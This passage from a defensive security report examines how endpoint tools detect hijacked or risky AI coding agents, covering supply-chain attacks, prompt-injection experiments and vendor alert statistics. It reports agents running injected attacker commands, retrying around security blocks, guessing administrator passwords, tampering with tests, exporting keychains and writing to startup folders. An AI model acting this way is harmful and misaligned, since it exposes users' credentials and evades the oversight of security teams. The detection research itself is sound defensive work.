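The change to the shell files is probably the most practical of these signals, since many sensors record file changes and a project dependency rarely needs to change those files. File reads are less useful because npm and the malicious script both run as `node`, so a record of `node` opening `.npmrc` could come from either. StepSecurity's tool flagged the connection to GitHub's API as abnormal during an install. That works well on a build machine with a fixed routine, but GitHub is one of the most common destinations on a laptop, so the analyst would have to trace the connection to the install script.

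The new repository is the clearest sign, but it appears after the theft and often in the developer's personal account, where the company can't see it. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations whose data it had found. The vast majority replied that they had not known about the attack.

Elastic later published a rule, *Elastic Defend Alert from Package Manager Install Ancestry*, that links existing alerts to package installs (Elastic, 2026). It starts from alerts that Elastic's endpoint product has already raised, for example for malicious behaviour or a malicious file, so an ordinary install doesn't trigger it. The rule compares each alerted process's stored list of ancestors with the identifiers of known npm, Python and Rust installers, and raises a critical alert if one matches. The installer can be several levels above the suspicious process, so the rule avoids the direct-parent problem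 that limits the OpenClaw rules. However, it misses any malicious process that hasn't already triggered an alert.

npm has since changed the behaviour that the Nx attacker relied on. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July that version 12 no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them. The block includes automatic node-gyp builds, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains. Two rival installers, pnpm and Bun, already had similar defaults. With npm 12, the command skips the scripts and ends with a list of the packages concerned, and a developer can approve the trusted ones with `npm approve-scripts`.

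This should make child processes under an installer rarer and so more informative, at least on machines that have upgraded. But an agent allowed to run shell commands can also run `npm approve-scripts`, perhaps only because a build failed when a compiled component was missing. That command is worth searching for in the shells that agents start. The new default also doesn't inspect the rest of a package's code, which runs as soon as a program loads it.

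### When the agent installs the poisoned package

The LiteLLM attack of 24 March 2026 needed no install script. LiteLLM is a Python library that provides a common way to call models from different companies. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that an attacker uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the library's proxy component. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files each time it starts, so any Python program in the same environment would run the malware, even if it never used LiteLLM.

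The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, `.env` files and shell history, encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The domain looks like LiteLLM's but isn't, so the connection is easy to overlook in a network log.

The security company SentinelOne reports that the AI agent Claude Code, running with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` on a customer's Mac, updated LiteLLM to a poisoned version during its normal work. The process tree beneath Claude Code included zsh, bash, Node.js, ssh and uv (a Python package installer), all of which are plausible in a routine update. SentinelOne's product reacted to a `python3.12` process whose command line decoded base64 text and executed the result. It killed the process chain, which had 424 related events, in under 44 seconds.

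SentinelOne is advertising its own product, and its account is not fully consistent. It says the malware was blocked before it could run, but also that it was caught while running, so it is unclear whether any data left the machine. The central claim is still credible because LiteLLM confirms the poisoned versions, and FutureSearch, an AI research company, found the same kind of Python command on one of its own Macs that day. Only SentinelOne's record shows Claude Code at the top of the process tree.

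At FutureSearch, a process started by an agent runtime downloaded the package without any decision by a model. Cursor automatically started an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. It used `uvx`, which downloads a Python program's dependencies and then runs it. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that the server's LiteLLM dependency had no fixed version, so `uvx` fetched the newest one, six minutes after the attacker had uploaded it. The company's main project restricted LiteLLM to older versions and was not compromised.

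The malware was exposed by a mistake in its first step, which started another Python process that loaded the same `.pth` file and started another in turn. The Mac froze with about 11,000 processes, and the engineer using it forced a restart. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the engineer's subsequent investigation with Claude Code. Claude at first ruled out malware, arguing that Claude Code itself passes encoded Python in this way and that it was reassuring that "all parents trace back to Claude Code, uv, or zsh".

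Claude was examining records from an earlier, unrelated shutdown, which was part of the problem. But the reasoning would have been unsound even with the right records, because a poisoned package that an agent installs also has the agent, the installer and a shell as its ancestors. Familiar ancestors therefore don't show that a process is safe. The engineer was unconvinced and kept asking, and Claude found the `.pth` file in the installer's cache 27 minutes after the investigation began. Later the engineer reopened Cursor, which triggered the malicious package again.

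Some install detections also miss this route. Elastic's ancestry rule includes `uv pip install` and `uv add` but not `uvx`. The `.pth` file runs whenever Python starts, so the malicious process can appear hours after the installer has exited, under a test or an unrelated script in the process tree. Linking that process to the install then requires file records that show which process wrote `litellm_init.pth` and when.

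LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. That looks too short, because FutureSearch downloaded a poisoned copy from PyPI at 11:58. Still, both this attack and the Nx attack were over within hours. Kurmi describes a StepSecurity check that rejects code changes that add package versions less than two days old. A similar delay on developers' machines, covering agents and MCP servers too, would have kept out the poisoned versions in both cases.

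### Elastic's rule for permission-bypass flags

In the Nx attack, the malware supplied the bypass flag, whereas in the attack on a SentinelOne customer's Mac, the session that installed the package already had one. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* (2026), a detection rule from June, raises a medium-severity alert when Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot's command-line agent or OpenCode starts with a flag that removes or reduces approval requirements. The rule would treat the two launches alike because it does not examine the parent process.

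The rule would probably have caught the Gemini launches in the Nx attack. It would have missed Amazon Q, which is not on the list, and possibly some copies of Claude Code. When Claude Code runs under Node.js, the rule matches only if the arguments contain the package name `@anthropic-ai/claude-code`, and a launch through a shortcut such as `/usr/local/bin/claude` may not include it. For Codex and Gemini CLI, the rule matches either the package name or the shortcut. Newer copies of Claude Code avoid this problem because they run under their own name.

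Elastic labels the rule "Noise: High". It produces an alert for every launch with a bypass flag, whether or not the session does anything malicious. Many of these alerts come from ordinary use. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, so many see little point in answering them.

The query contains no exceptions, but Elastic's notes describe cases where a security team may want to add them, by machine or by user group. One is deliberate use of these flags in approved sandboxes or build-server images that have no outbound network access. Another is an internal script that starts agents with the flags. Exempting sandboxes is consistent with Anthropic's advice on bypass mode.

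The network condition is hard to meet because an agent has to reach its model, usually over the internet, and a build server normally has to download packages. Many teams will therefore be tempted to exempt build servers that have network access. Those servers can hold publishing tokens and cloud credentials, and Wiz found that the Nx malware had run in build pipelines as well as on laptops. A safer exception would also specify the expected parent process, such as the program that runs the build jobs. An agent started by a package's install script on the same server would then still raise an alert.

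Administrators can also reduce the noise by turning off bypass mode in Claude Code with Anthropic's `disableBypassPermissionsMode` setting. Few developers on those machines would then have a reason to keep typing the flag, so an alert for it would deserve much more attention.

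## Sophos's week of telemetry: harmless agents that look like attackers

Elastic's noise labels show that ordinary agent use triggers detection rules, but not which kinds of behaviour trigger them. *When AI agents look like attackers* (July 2026), from the security company Sophos, breaks rule hits down by kind of behaviour. Sophos took seven days of June telemetry from its behavioural engine on Windows and counted the rule hits from processes beneath an AI agent in the process tree. The examples include Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

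The engine has blocking rules, which stop matching actions, and silent rules, which only record them. Sophos sorted the hits by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by purpose.

| Tactic | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | under 10% |
| Execution | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | 4.1% at most | 38.5% |
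| Command and control | 4.1% at most | 34.0% |

Evasion means hiding from security software, and command and control means directing a compromised machine from outside. Sophos attributes the silent hits to network calls, child processes and command-line patterns that agents share with attackers.

The 56.2% depends partly on which rules Sophos chooses to make blocking. Sophos presumably reserves blocking for behaviour with few innocent explanations, so credential access could lead that column even if agents seldom touched credentials. Sophos also counts unique machines, so a laptop where an agent hit a rule fifty times in the week counts the same as one where it did so once. The shares therefore show how widely each behaviour occurred but are a poor guide to the volume of alerts.

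Another 4.1% of blocking hits came from Adaptive Attack Protection, a stricter mode for machines that appear to be under attack. All of these hits that Sophos examined involved programs with low reputation scores, and none appeared malicious. Some of the programs may have been newly compiled by developers and so had no reputation yet.

### The size of the sample

Sophos doesn't publish the number of machines, but its percentages suggest it was small. The smallest total that gives 56.2%, 28.8% and 4.1% is 73, with 41, 21 and 3 hits respectively. The four credential rules account for 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5% of their group, and the smallest total that fits those percentages is 47. The two totals are compatible because 41 machines could produce 47 hits if a few set off more than one credential rule. Larger totals could round to the same percentages, but both charts would be unlikely to fit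 such small totals by chance. If this reading is right, the headline figure comes from a few dozen machines, while Sophos (2026) reports having over 625,000 customers.

The study also doesn't give a rate per agent session. The 41 machines could indicate a serious nuisance or a rare one, depending on whether 400 or 40,000 machines ran agents that week. Sophos says the shift in its telemetry is "not large yet" but that the trend is clear, though a single week of data can't establish a trend.

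The study also doesn't include a confirmed attack, so it can't show how a hijacked agent's hits would differ from these. It doesn't give the share of hits that proved harmless. In a later count, the security company Intezer classed 94.1% of AI-related alerts as noise, according to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026). Sophos does provide a handful of process trees in enough detail to judge one by one.

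### A browser skill that decrypts saved logins

The most frequent credential rule, Creds_3b, matches processes that decrypt browser credentials through the Data Protection API (DPAPI). This Windows service encrypts data so that only the same user's account can decrypt it. Sophos traced hits to GStack, a popular pack of skills for coding agents, whose `/browse` skill lets an agent operate a browser. In simplified form, the tree was:

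```
claude                   agent runtime
└─ bash                  shell
   └─ browse.exe         GStack's browser tool
      └─ node.exe        helper process
         └─ powershell   decrypts a value through DPAPI
```

Chromium-based browsers such as Chrome and Edge encrypt their cookies with a key, and on Windows they long relied on DPAPI to protect that key. SpecterOps' *Dough No! Revisiting Cookie Theft* (2025) explains that any other process under the user's account could decrypt the key and then the cookies. Google announced a stronger scheme for Chrome 127. GStack's PowerShell command reads an encrypted value from its input, has Windows decrypt it and returns the result. The command line therefore shows that a decryption took place but not which browser the data came from, and a password stealer could use the same command.

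The GStack skill imports the user's browser cookies so that the agent can work on sites that need an account without logging in again. A cookie can prove to a website that someone has already logged in. According to the skill's directory page, skills.sh's *setup-browser-cookies* (2026), the user first chooses which sites' cookies to import. That choice is the best evidence of consent, but it doesn't appear in the process tree.

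Sophos considers this case almost certainly benign but still thinks the rule was right to block it. That seems correct, because after the import the agent has live logins and reads web pages, any of which could contain a prompt injection. Socket's *setup-browser-cookies* (2026), a security audit from May, found no clear malware and found that importing cookies fits the skill's stated purpose. It still called the skill suspicious because the surrounding framework adds telemetry, optional remote syncing and unrelated changes to project files.

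### Closed browsers and a list of stored logins

Another process tree looks more suspicious. Claude Code started `taskkill.exe` several times to close browser processes, then ran a Python script called `decrypt_wp_pass.py` that read the browser's credential store. A running browser can lock its database files, so closing it first would make sense for both legitimate password recovery and password theft. The file name may mean that a developer was trying to recover a lost WordPress password, but that is a guess.

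The same tree contains `cmdkey.exe /list`, which lists the entries and user names saved in Windows Credential Manager but doesn't reveal the passwords. Sophos overstates this somewhat by describing the command as dumping the credentials, though an intruder could still use the list to decide what to steal. Claude Code was running with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, so probably no one had approved these commands individually.

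Sophos asks whether this activity was malicious but doesn't answer, saying only that it would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call. The Hacker News, reporting on the study, says the agents "are not malicious". The published evidence doesn't support that certainty for this process tree, because it includes neither the user's request nor the script's contents.

### Codex and the Python installer

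In the clearest harmless case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org, the language's official site, using `certutil` and then `bitsadmin`, another Windows program that can transfer files.

| Time | Attempt | Rule that blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | `certutil` | Lateral_1b |
| 06:47:36 | `certutil` with a different output path | Lateral_1b |
| 06:57:44 | several more `certutil` variations | Lateral_1b |
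| 06:57:47 | `bitsadmin`, same web address | Exec_5a |

Both programs are well-known living-off-the-land tools, and few developers would choose either to fetch an installer. Sophos says Codex turned to them unprompted, which is likely, although the published record doesn't include the user's request. One retry came after one second and the change of tool after three, but about ten minutes passed in between, so a rule that looks for repeated attempts within one minute would split the activity into two short episodes. Sophos doesn't report whether Codex got the installer.

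Agents also triggered Exec_16a, a rule more than five years old that looks for PowerShell commands that attackers have disguised with a particular string-formatting technique. Agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting for harmless reasons, and Sophos has adjusted the rule to reduce false positives.

### Cursor and the startup folder

In the last example, Cursor ran a PowerShell script from the user's temporary folder. The script tried to write a file called `Launch-EZConvert-ConsoleOnly.vbs` to the Windows startup folder, whose contents run each time the user logs in. The rule Persist_2a blocked the write.

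A developer building a file converter might well ask for it to start automatically. But malware also uses this folder for persistence, and an attacker can easily choose an innocent-sounding file name. Sophos did not have the contents of the file and says it can't confirm the intent. The command line gave only the path of the script, which had a random identifier for a name, so the only part of the record that could settle the matter is missing.

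### AIShellJack: what hijacked assistants ran

A controlled experiment with poisoned coding-rule files supplies some of the comparison that Sophos lacks. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fully describes AIShellJack, the test framework used in the experiment. The researchers adapted its payloads, which cover 70 ATT&CK techniques, from Atomic Red Team, an open library of tests that companies use to check whether their security software detects attacks.

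The researchers made 2,826 runs, each on a Linux virtual machine where the assistant had three minutes to refactor a project's code. They had switched on automatic approval, so no person could stop a command.

A run counted as a success if the assistant's commands matched the planted aim, even in part. This is a lenient test, but the researchers checked 339 runs by hand and found that the automatic scoring was right in 99.1% of them. About nine in ten successful attacks had carried out the whole action. The results for one TypeScript project show how much the editor and the model mattered:

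| Editor | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.2.2 | automatic choice | 83.4% |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Across five projects, Cursor with automatic model selection carried out 68.2% of the credential-access attacks and 62.7% of the persistence attacks. Sophos's most defensible rules block these two kinds of behaviour.

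Some newer models resist prompt injection far better. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for attacks that hid instructions in content the GPT-5.6 models processed. Anthropic says its later model Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan.

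Other recent results are much worse. When the same Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, single attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. In July 2026, Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University tested coding agents with 696 malicious variants of GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests attached to a project. *IssueTrojanBench*, their paper, reports a 79% success rate for these attacks. The low figures for coding come mostly from the companies that make the models, so a security team has reason to expect fewer hijacked agents than in 2025, but still some.

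The command logs remain more useful than the success rates. In the TypeScript project, the most frequent commands were `mkdir`, `cd`, `echo` and `find`, with 35 to 51 uses each. More alarming commands were rarer, with 10 uses of `curl`, 9 of `systemctl`, which manages system services, and 6 of `useradd`, which creates accounts. Ordinary commands were more common partly because the assistants were also refactoring code, as a hijacked assistant on a real laptop would be. An analyst would therefore find the harmful commands mixed with ordinary ones under the same parent process.

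### Retrying after a block

Sophos points out that switching tools after a block used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it too, as in the Codex example. That is only one case, but two recent benchmarks show how often agents do this.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under restrictions modelled on those of large companies: a list of permitted internet domains, read-only system folders and no administrator rights. The agents saw only the errors that the operating system or network returned, with no explanation. About a third of the runs under the strictest policy hit at least one block. Runs that hit the network restriction were refused 10.5 times on average, mostly because the agent kept trying. On the tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that ended early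 rose only from 2.4% without restrictions to 2.7% with them.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repair tasks that a fault in the environment made impossible, such as missing permission to change the source folder. By about the eighth step, the agents usually had enough evidence to conclude that they could not succeed without outside help. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% continued to the 80-step limit.

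There is less evidence about hijacked agents. The assistant in AIShellJack narrowed its search for cloud credentials, but no security software had blocked it. Liu and colleagues conclude that a hijacked assistant will work around errors until it achieves the attacker's goal. That is plausible, since a hijacked agent uses the same model and runtime as a harmless one, but nobody seems to have measured how hijacked agents respond to an EDR block.

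An event is evidence of an attack only to the extent that it is more common in attacks than in ordinary work:

odds of attack after a retry = odds before × (retry rate of hijacked agents ÷ retry rate of harmless agents)

Suppose hijacked agents retried after 90% of blocks and harmless ones after 80%. These figures are invented but plausible given the two benchmarks. At those rates, a retry would raise the odds of an attack by only an eighth, too little to justify an alert.

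The content of the next attempt is more informative. Codex switched tools but kept the same python.org address, so an analyst could check the address once for all the retries. A search for passwords after a blocked download would be much more worrying because the agent's aim would have changed, but it wouldn't prove that the agent had been hijacked. Chen and colleagues studied runs with no attacker present, and in 3.89% of them the agent made an unsafe request after it had enough evidence to stop. These requests included guessing administrator passwords, trying to read protected credentials, and tampering with tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate, at 18.0% of runs. A harmless agent can become a credential risk because something blocked it, so a rule that protects credentials is useful whether or not an attacker is involved.

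### Which rules to relax and which to keep

Sophos advises in general terms that some rules need tuning for known agents, while others should keep firing because the activity is risky whoever starts it. The Hacker News turns this into specific steps. It suggests narrowing execution rules by the agent's process and its children, by the workspace or temporary folder, or by the reputation of the download site, and leaving credential rules as they are.

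The "or" in that advice is a problem because each condition is weak alone. A hijacked agent has the same parent process as a harmless one, so an exemption by parent would cover every attack in AIShellJack that ran through the assistant's terminal. An exemption by temporary folder is no safer, since Cursor's startup script ran from one. Reputation would have separated python.org from the bare IP address in the ClawHavoc campaign, but it would not have flagged PyPI, which is as reputable as python.org and delivered the poisoned LiteLLM versions. Requiring all three conditions is safer, but each exception should still apply to only one rule. An exception for PowerShell in Cursor's temporary folder would then have left the startup-folder rule in force.

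Adding exceptions to general rules also has an advantage over replacing them with rules written for agents. When Liu and colleagues told the assistant to put commands into a source file instead of running them, 277 of 314 runs produced a file with matching malicious content. If a developer later runs such a file from a terminal, the commands have no agent among their ancestor processes, but a rule that applies to every process can still catch them.

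Applied to Sophos's examples, this gives roughly the following division.

| Behaviour beneath an agent | Sophos's rule | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell with unusual string formatting | Exec_16a | exempt formatting that known agents produce |
| Download through `certutil` or `bitsadmin` | Lateral_1b, Exec_5a | keep the block; lower the alert's priority if parent, folder and site are all expected |
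| Low-reputation program | Adaptive Attack Protection | check whether the project's own build produced it |
| Decryption of browser data | Creds_3b | keep |
| Script that reads browser credentials | Creds_6a or Creds_2d | keep |
| List of Credential Manager entries | not named | keep |
| Write to the startup folder | Persist_2a | keep |

The download row is debatable. The Hacker News treats repeated downloads as noise, while Sophos lists cycling through such tools among the behaviors defenders are right to flag. Defenders can satisfy both views by blocking the downloads without having an analyst investigate each attempt to reach python.org. The block does little harm because an agent has better ways to fetch Python than `certutil`.

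The startup-folder rule is worth keeping because coding work rarely involves adding programs to that folder, and the effects last after the session ends. A developer who wants the program to start at login can add it by hand in a few seconds.

### What the remaining blocks cost developers

Under the strictest policy in the study by Davidovich and colleagues, task completion rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all 12 agents, and the average cost per task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible. In two tasks examined closely, the median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because agents built workarounds, such as compiling tools from source. These workarounds start compilers and further downloads, so a block may well create more telemetry than the action it prevented would have.

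That policy was far broader than the rules in the table, however, and most of the damage was concentrated in particular tasks. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the policy, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On 32 others, where the policy broke the standard solution but left another way, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. This suggests that a block does more harm when the standard solution depends on the blocked action. Many coding tasks normally involve installing software and very few involve decrypting browser passwords, which supports relaxing the execution rules first. The study can't directly confirm that credential rules do little harm, because its policy left all files readable.

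Developers who use GStack to import cookies through DPAPI on Windows can't do so with Creds_3b in force. They could log in by hand in the agent's browser instead, ideally with a test account. Manual login takes longer but doesn't give the agent their everyday sessions.

How a control blocks activity also affects how much harmless work it disrupts. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research group that kept its coding agent away from certain files and counted 64 refused commands in seven weeks. The rules matched the text of a whole command line, so when the agent chained a forbidden file transfer to two harmless commands, the runtime refused all three. None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files. An endpoint product that stops only the offending process avoids this side effect, but one that kills the whole process chain, as SentinelOne's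 did in the LiteLLM case, can also end the agent's session.

Unexplained blocks are particularly frustrating. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public complaints about coding agents, includes three episodes in which a control blocked an action the user had clearly authorised and offered no way forward. In one, Codex's desktop app had full access but refused to delete cache folders the user had already checked, giving only the message "blocked by policy".

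Agents waste less effort on blocked actions when they can ask for help. When Chen and colleagues gave their agents a tool for handing problems to a person, with instructions for using it, the share that ran to the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share that made unsafe requests after they had enough evidence to stop fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. An EDR product could support this by returning a message that names the policy and a contact, although Chen and colleagues didn't test that. With the tool, however, ten runs gave up on temporary faults that would have cleared if the agent had tried again.

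## Intezer's count of 73,000 AI-related alerts

Sophos's figures cover one week and probably a few dozen machines. Intezer's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, published on 25 August 2026, covers much more data, about 16.9 million alerts from many companies. About 73,000 of those alerts (0.43%) related to AI, and Intezer sorted these into three groups. The counts below are calculated from its percentages.

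| Group | What it contains | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | legitimate activity that set off a detection | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Unsafe use | a genuine exposure without a compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attacks | a compromise or an attacker's operation | 0.02% | 15 |

Intezer sells automated alert triage, in which software investigates each alert, gives a verdict and responds. It also sorted these alerts itself, and a growing number of false alarms is a good argument for its product. The tiny share of attacks among AI-related alerts is still believable, because it isn't unusually low compared with what academic research found before agents were common. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts that one security team received between 2018 and 2022. They linked 0.01% of the alerts to successful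 attacks, while 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason.

The "AI-related" label includes phishing emails, software installers and employees connecting ChatGPT to company accounts, as well as programs that agents start. Intezer doesn't report how many of the 73,000 alerts had an agent runtime in the process tree.

The trend is clearly upward, but its speed is also uncertain. Intezer reports a 685% rise from February to June, or nearly eightfold, but its closing section says alerts grew "18-fold in six months". The larger figure probably starts earlier. Intezer limits the 685% to months when reporting was stable across regions, so the 18-fold rise may partly reflect regions that had only just begun to report. Intezer also gained customers during the study, which would add alerts even if no company used more AI. It also says volume is "doubling and tripling" each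 month, which fits the 685% poorly because four monthly doublings would be a sixteenfold rise.

### Attacks that borrowed AI brand names

The 15 or so real attacks were lures that used the names of AI companies. One email cited a supposed contract with Anthropic to make a large payment request look legitimate. Another invited the recipient to a fake Gemini advertising workspace, and a third promoted an "OpenAI Partner Summit" through Zoom's genuine servers. No organisation's own agent carried out any of the attacks. A rule for unusual child processes would not have flagged these emails, at least before someone acted on one.

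Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* describes a similar pattern in a year of customer investigations. Of 86 cases that analysts tagged as involving AI, 34 were real attacks, 25 were harmless developer tools and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. The share of real attacks is far higher than Intezer's because Sophos counted cases that analysts had opened, whereas Intezer counted raw alerts. Sophos added four cases from other investigations to the 34 attacks, and 30 of those 38 cases involved fake AI software, most often using the Claude name.

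Sophos did not confirm any compromise started by an agent. In two cases, including one with a poisoned LiteLLM package, it couldn't tell whether a person or an agent had installed the malware. SentinelOne recorded Claude Code installing LiteLLM, which shows that agents can start a compromise this way. The absence of such cases from Intezer's sample therefore suggests only that they were rare among the customers in it.

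### Routine work with alarming labels

For the detections that produced the most AI-related noise, between 77% and 99% of the alerts were benign. Their severity labels were unreliable. One detection at one customer produced 55% of all the alerts with a "critical" verdict. A developer's coding agent was setting up a shell environment using `Expand.exe`, a Windows program that unpacks compressed files, and the detection treated this as evidence of an intruder copying tools between machines. Intezer counts every alert, whereas Sophos counted each machine once, so a single busy customer can dominate Intezer's statistics. One narrow exception for this activity could remove more than half of the critical alerts.

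Another false alarm involved Codex and a detection for reverse shells. A reverse shell connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's and runs whatever commands come back. The process tree was roughly this:

```
Codex sandbox program        signed by OpenAI
└─ powershell.exe            finds a free port on 127.0.0.1
   ├─ cmd.exe
   ├─ python.exe             runs a script from the project folder
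   └─ conhost.exe            supports the console window
```

PowerShell was handling network ports, starting other programs and redirecting their output, all of which a reverse shell also does. But the port check used 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself, so it involved no outside computer. The command was in plain text, and the output went to log files in the project's folders. An analyst could resolve this case by reading the command line, but the process names alone would have made it look more suspicious.

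Some false alarms came from installing an AI product rather than using it. The genuine Claude Desktop installer set off a "Ransomware Operations detected" alert at several customers because of how it unpacks and updates its files. Exempting anything called `Claude Setup.exe` would be a mistake, because many of Sophos's real cases involved fake Claude software, including a repackaged `claude.exe` that loaded malware. An exception should at least require Anthropic's signature. Malware can still get through, because attackers sometimes place a malicious library beside a genuine signed program, which then loads it.

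### Unsafe use without an attacker

Intezer considers the roughly 4,200 cases of unsafe use the most deserving of attention. In these cases, the agent was doing what its user wanted and no attacker was involved, but the way it did the job exposed the user or the company to risk. In Microsoft's terms this is expected automation, so a detection that only tries to separate expected automation from opportunistic execution would miss it.

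In one case, an AI code editor started PowerShell, which started ngrok, a tool that makes a local service reachable from the internet. Ngrok opened a reverse tunnel with the user's own token. Developers use these tunnels to show unfinished work to a colleague or to test a service that needs to call back. But anyone who finds the address may be able to reach the local service, and the tunnel can stay open after the task ends if nobody closes it.

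In another case, an agent that needed one token exported the whole macOS keychain to a temporary file. Intezer gives the command as `security dump-keychain > /tmp/` and says it wrote out every stored secret. The printed command must be incomplete, since it ends in a folder instead of a file name. It also lacks the `-d` option, without which macOS lists the keychain's entries but not the passwords. If the agent did use that option, any process under the same account could have copied the passwords from the file while it existed. macOS has a command for reading a single entry, so the agent didn't need to export the whole keychain.

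The most alarming example began in Cursor:

```
Cursor.exe
└─ powershell.exe      runs temporary scripts
   └─ rundll32.exe     calls MiniDump in comsvcs.dll
```

`rundll32.exe` runs functions stored in Windows library files, and the MiniDump function saves a copy of another process's memory. Developers use such copies to find out why a program crashed. Intruders use the same function on LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, because its memory can contain passwords and other login secrets. Intezer thinks Cursor was probably trying to debug something, but it doesn't name the process whose memory Cursor copied, which an analyst would most need to know. A copy of the developer's own crashed program would be routine, while a copy of LSASS would justify an urgent response whatever the agent's purpose.

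Intezer lists this case under real attacks, even though it explains it as a debugging task that went too far. The groups also overlap for launches with a permission-bypass flag, which are the main type of unsafe use and, according to Intezer, the largest single source of false positives. One of its examples of noise is a Codex session started with `--yolo`. The boundary between the 94.1% and the 5.8% therefore depends on whether the person sorting the alerts judges the accuracy of each alert or the safety of the session.

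The same ambiguity explains an exception among the noisy detections, the ClickFix detection, for which only 37% of alerts were benign. ClickFix is a trick in which a web page persuades someone to paste a malicious command, but the detection also fires on agents launched with the bypass flag `--yolo`. According to Intezer, the remaining alerts mostly reflect legitimate but risky sessions, so the detection was accidentally catching bypass flags rather than ClickFix attacks. With a rule written for those flags, such as Elastic's, the analyst would at least know what had happened.

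### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alarms

Old and careless rules explain only part of the noise. When attacks are very rare, an accurate detector also produces mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 in 10,000 agent sessions is malicious, and that a detector flags 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions:

malicious sessions flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

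harmless sessions flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alerts that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = about 1 in 106

Harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones so heavily that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more false alerts than real ones. Catching every malicious session would raise the share of flagged sessions that are malicious to only 1 in 101. Reducing the share of harmless sessions wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 1 in 12.

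*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about security monitoring in general. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two thirds of the alarms to be right, a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 of the other records. Axelsson also warned against rules that might fire on harmless activity their designer didn't know about. The old Sophos rule for disguised PowerShell is an example, since agents now set it off. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the rarity of attacks among the main causes of alert fatigue.

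Intezer's 0.02% is a share of alerts, so it should be compared with the example's result of 1 in 106, not with the 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 5,000, it is far worse than that result. Intezer doesn't report the number of sessions behind its alerts, so how many agent sessions are malicious remains unknown.

A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose the team now alerts only if a flagged session also connects to an address that no other machine in the company has contacted, and that this happens in 80% of flagged malicious sessions and 2% of all harmless sessions. If the two signals are independent in harmless sessions, it also happens in 2% of the wrongly flagged ones. But both signals may have a common cause, such as installing an obscure package, and then the share is higher. The table assumes 20% for that case.

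| Alert condition | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| Both, fully independent | 76 | 200 | 1 in 3.6 |
| Both, partly independent | 76 | 2,000 | 1 in 27 |

Even partial independence makes the alerts about four times as reliable, but the team now misses 24 of the 100 malicious sessions instead of 5.

Two signals from the same group often have the same cause. An agent that writes long PowerShell commands will tend to set off several process rules at once, and the extra alerts add little information. A credential signal followed by a network signal, as in one of Red Canary's searches, is usually more informative. An agent that exports the keychain may just need a token, but few coding tasks would then require it to send the file to an unfamiliar server.

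### The risk of closing alerts automatically

Intezer's platform closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, about 59,600, without showing them to an analyst. It escalated 5.4% to a person and marked the rest for follow-up. The platform had rated 79.8% of the alerts benign, so it must have closed at least about 1,400 that it had rated suspicious or malicious. Intezer doesn't explain why, though there may be sound reasons, such as a customer's confirmation that the activity was authorised.

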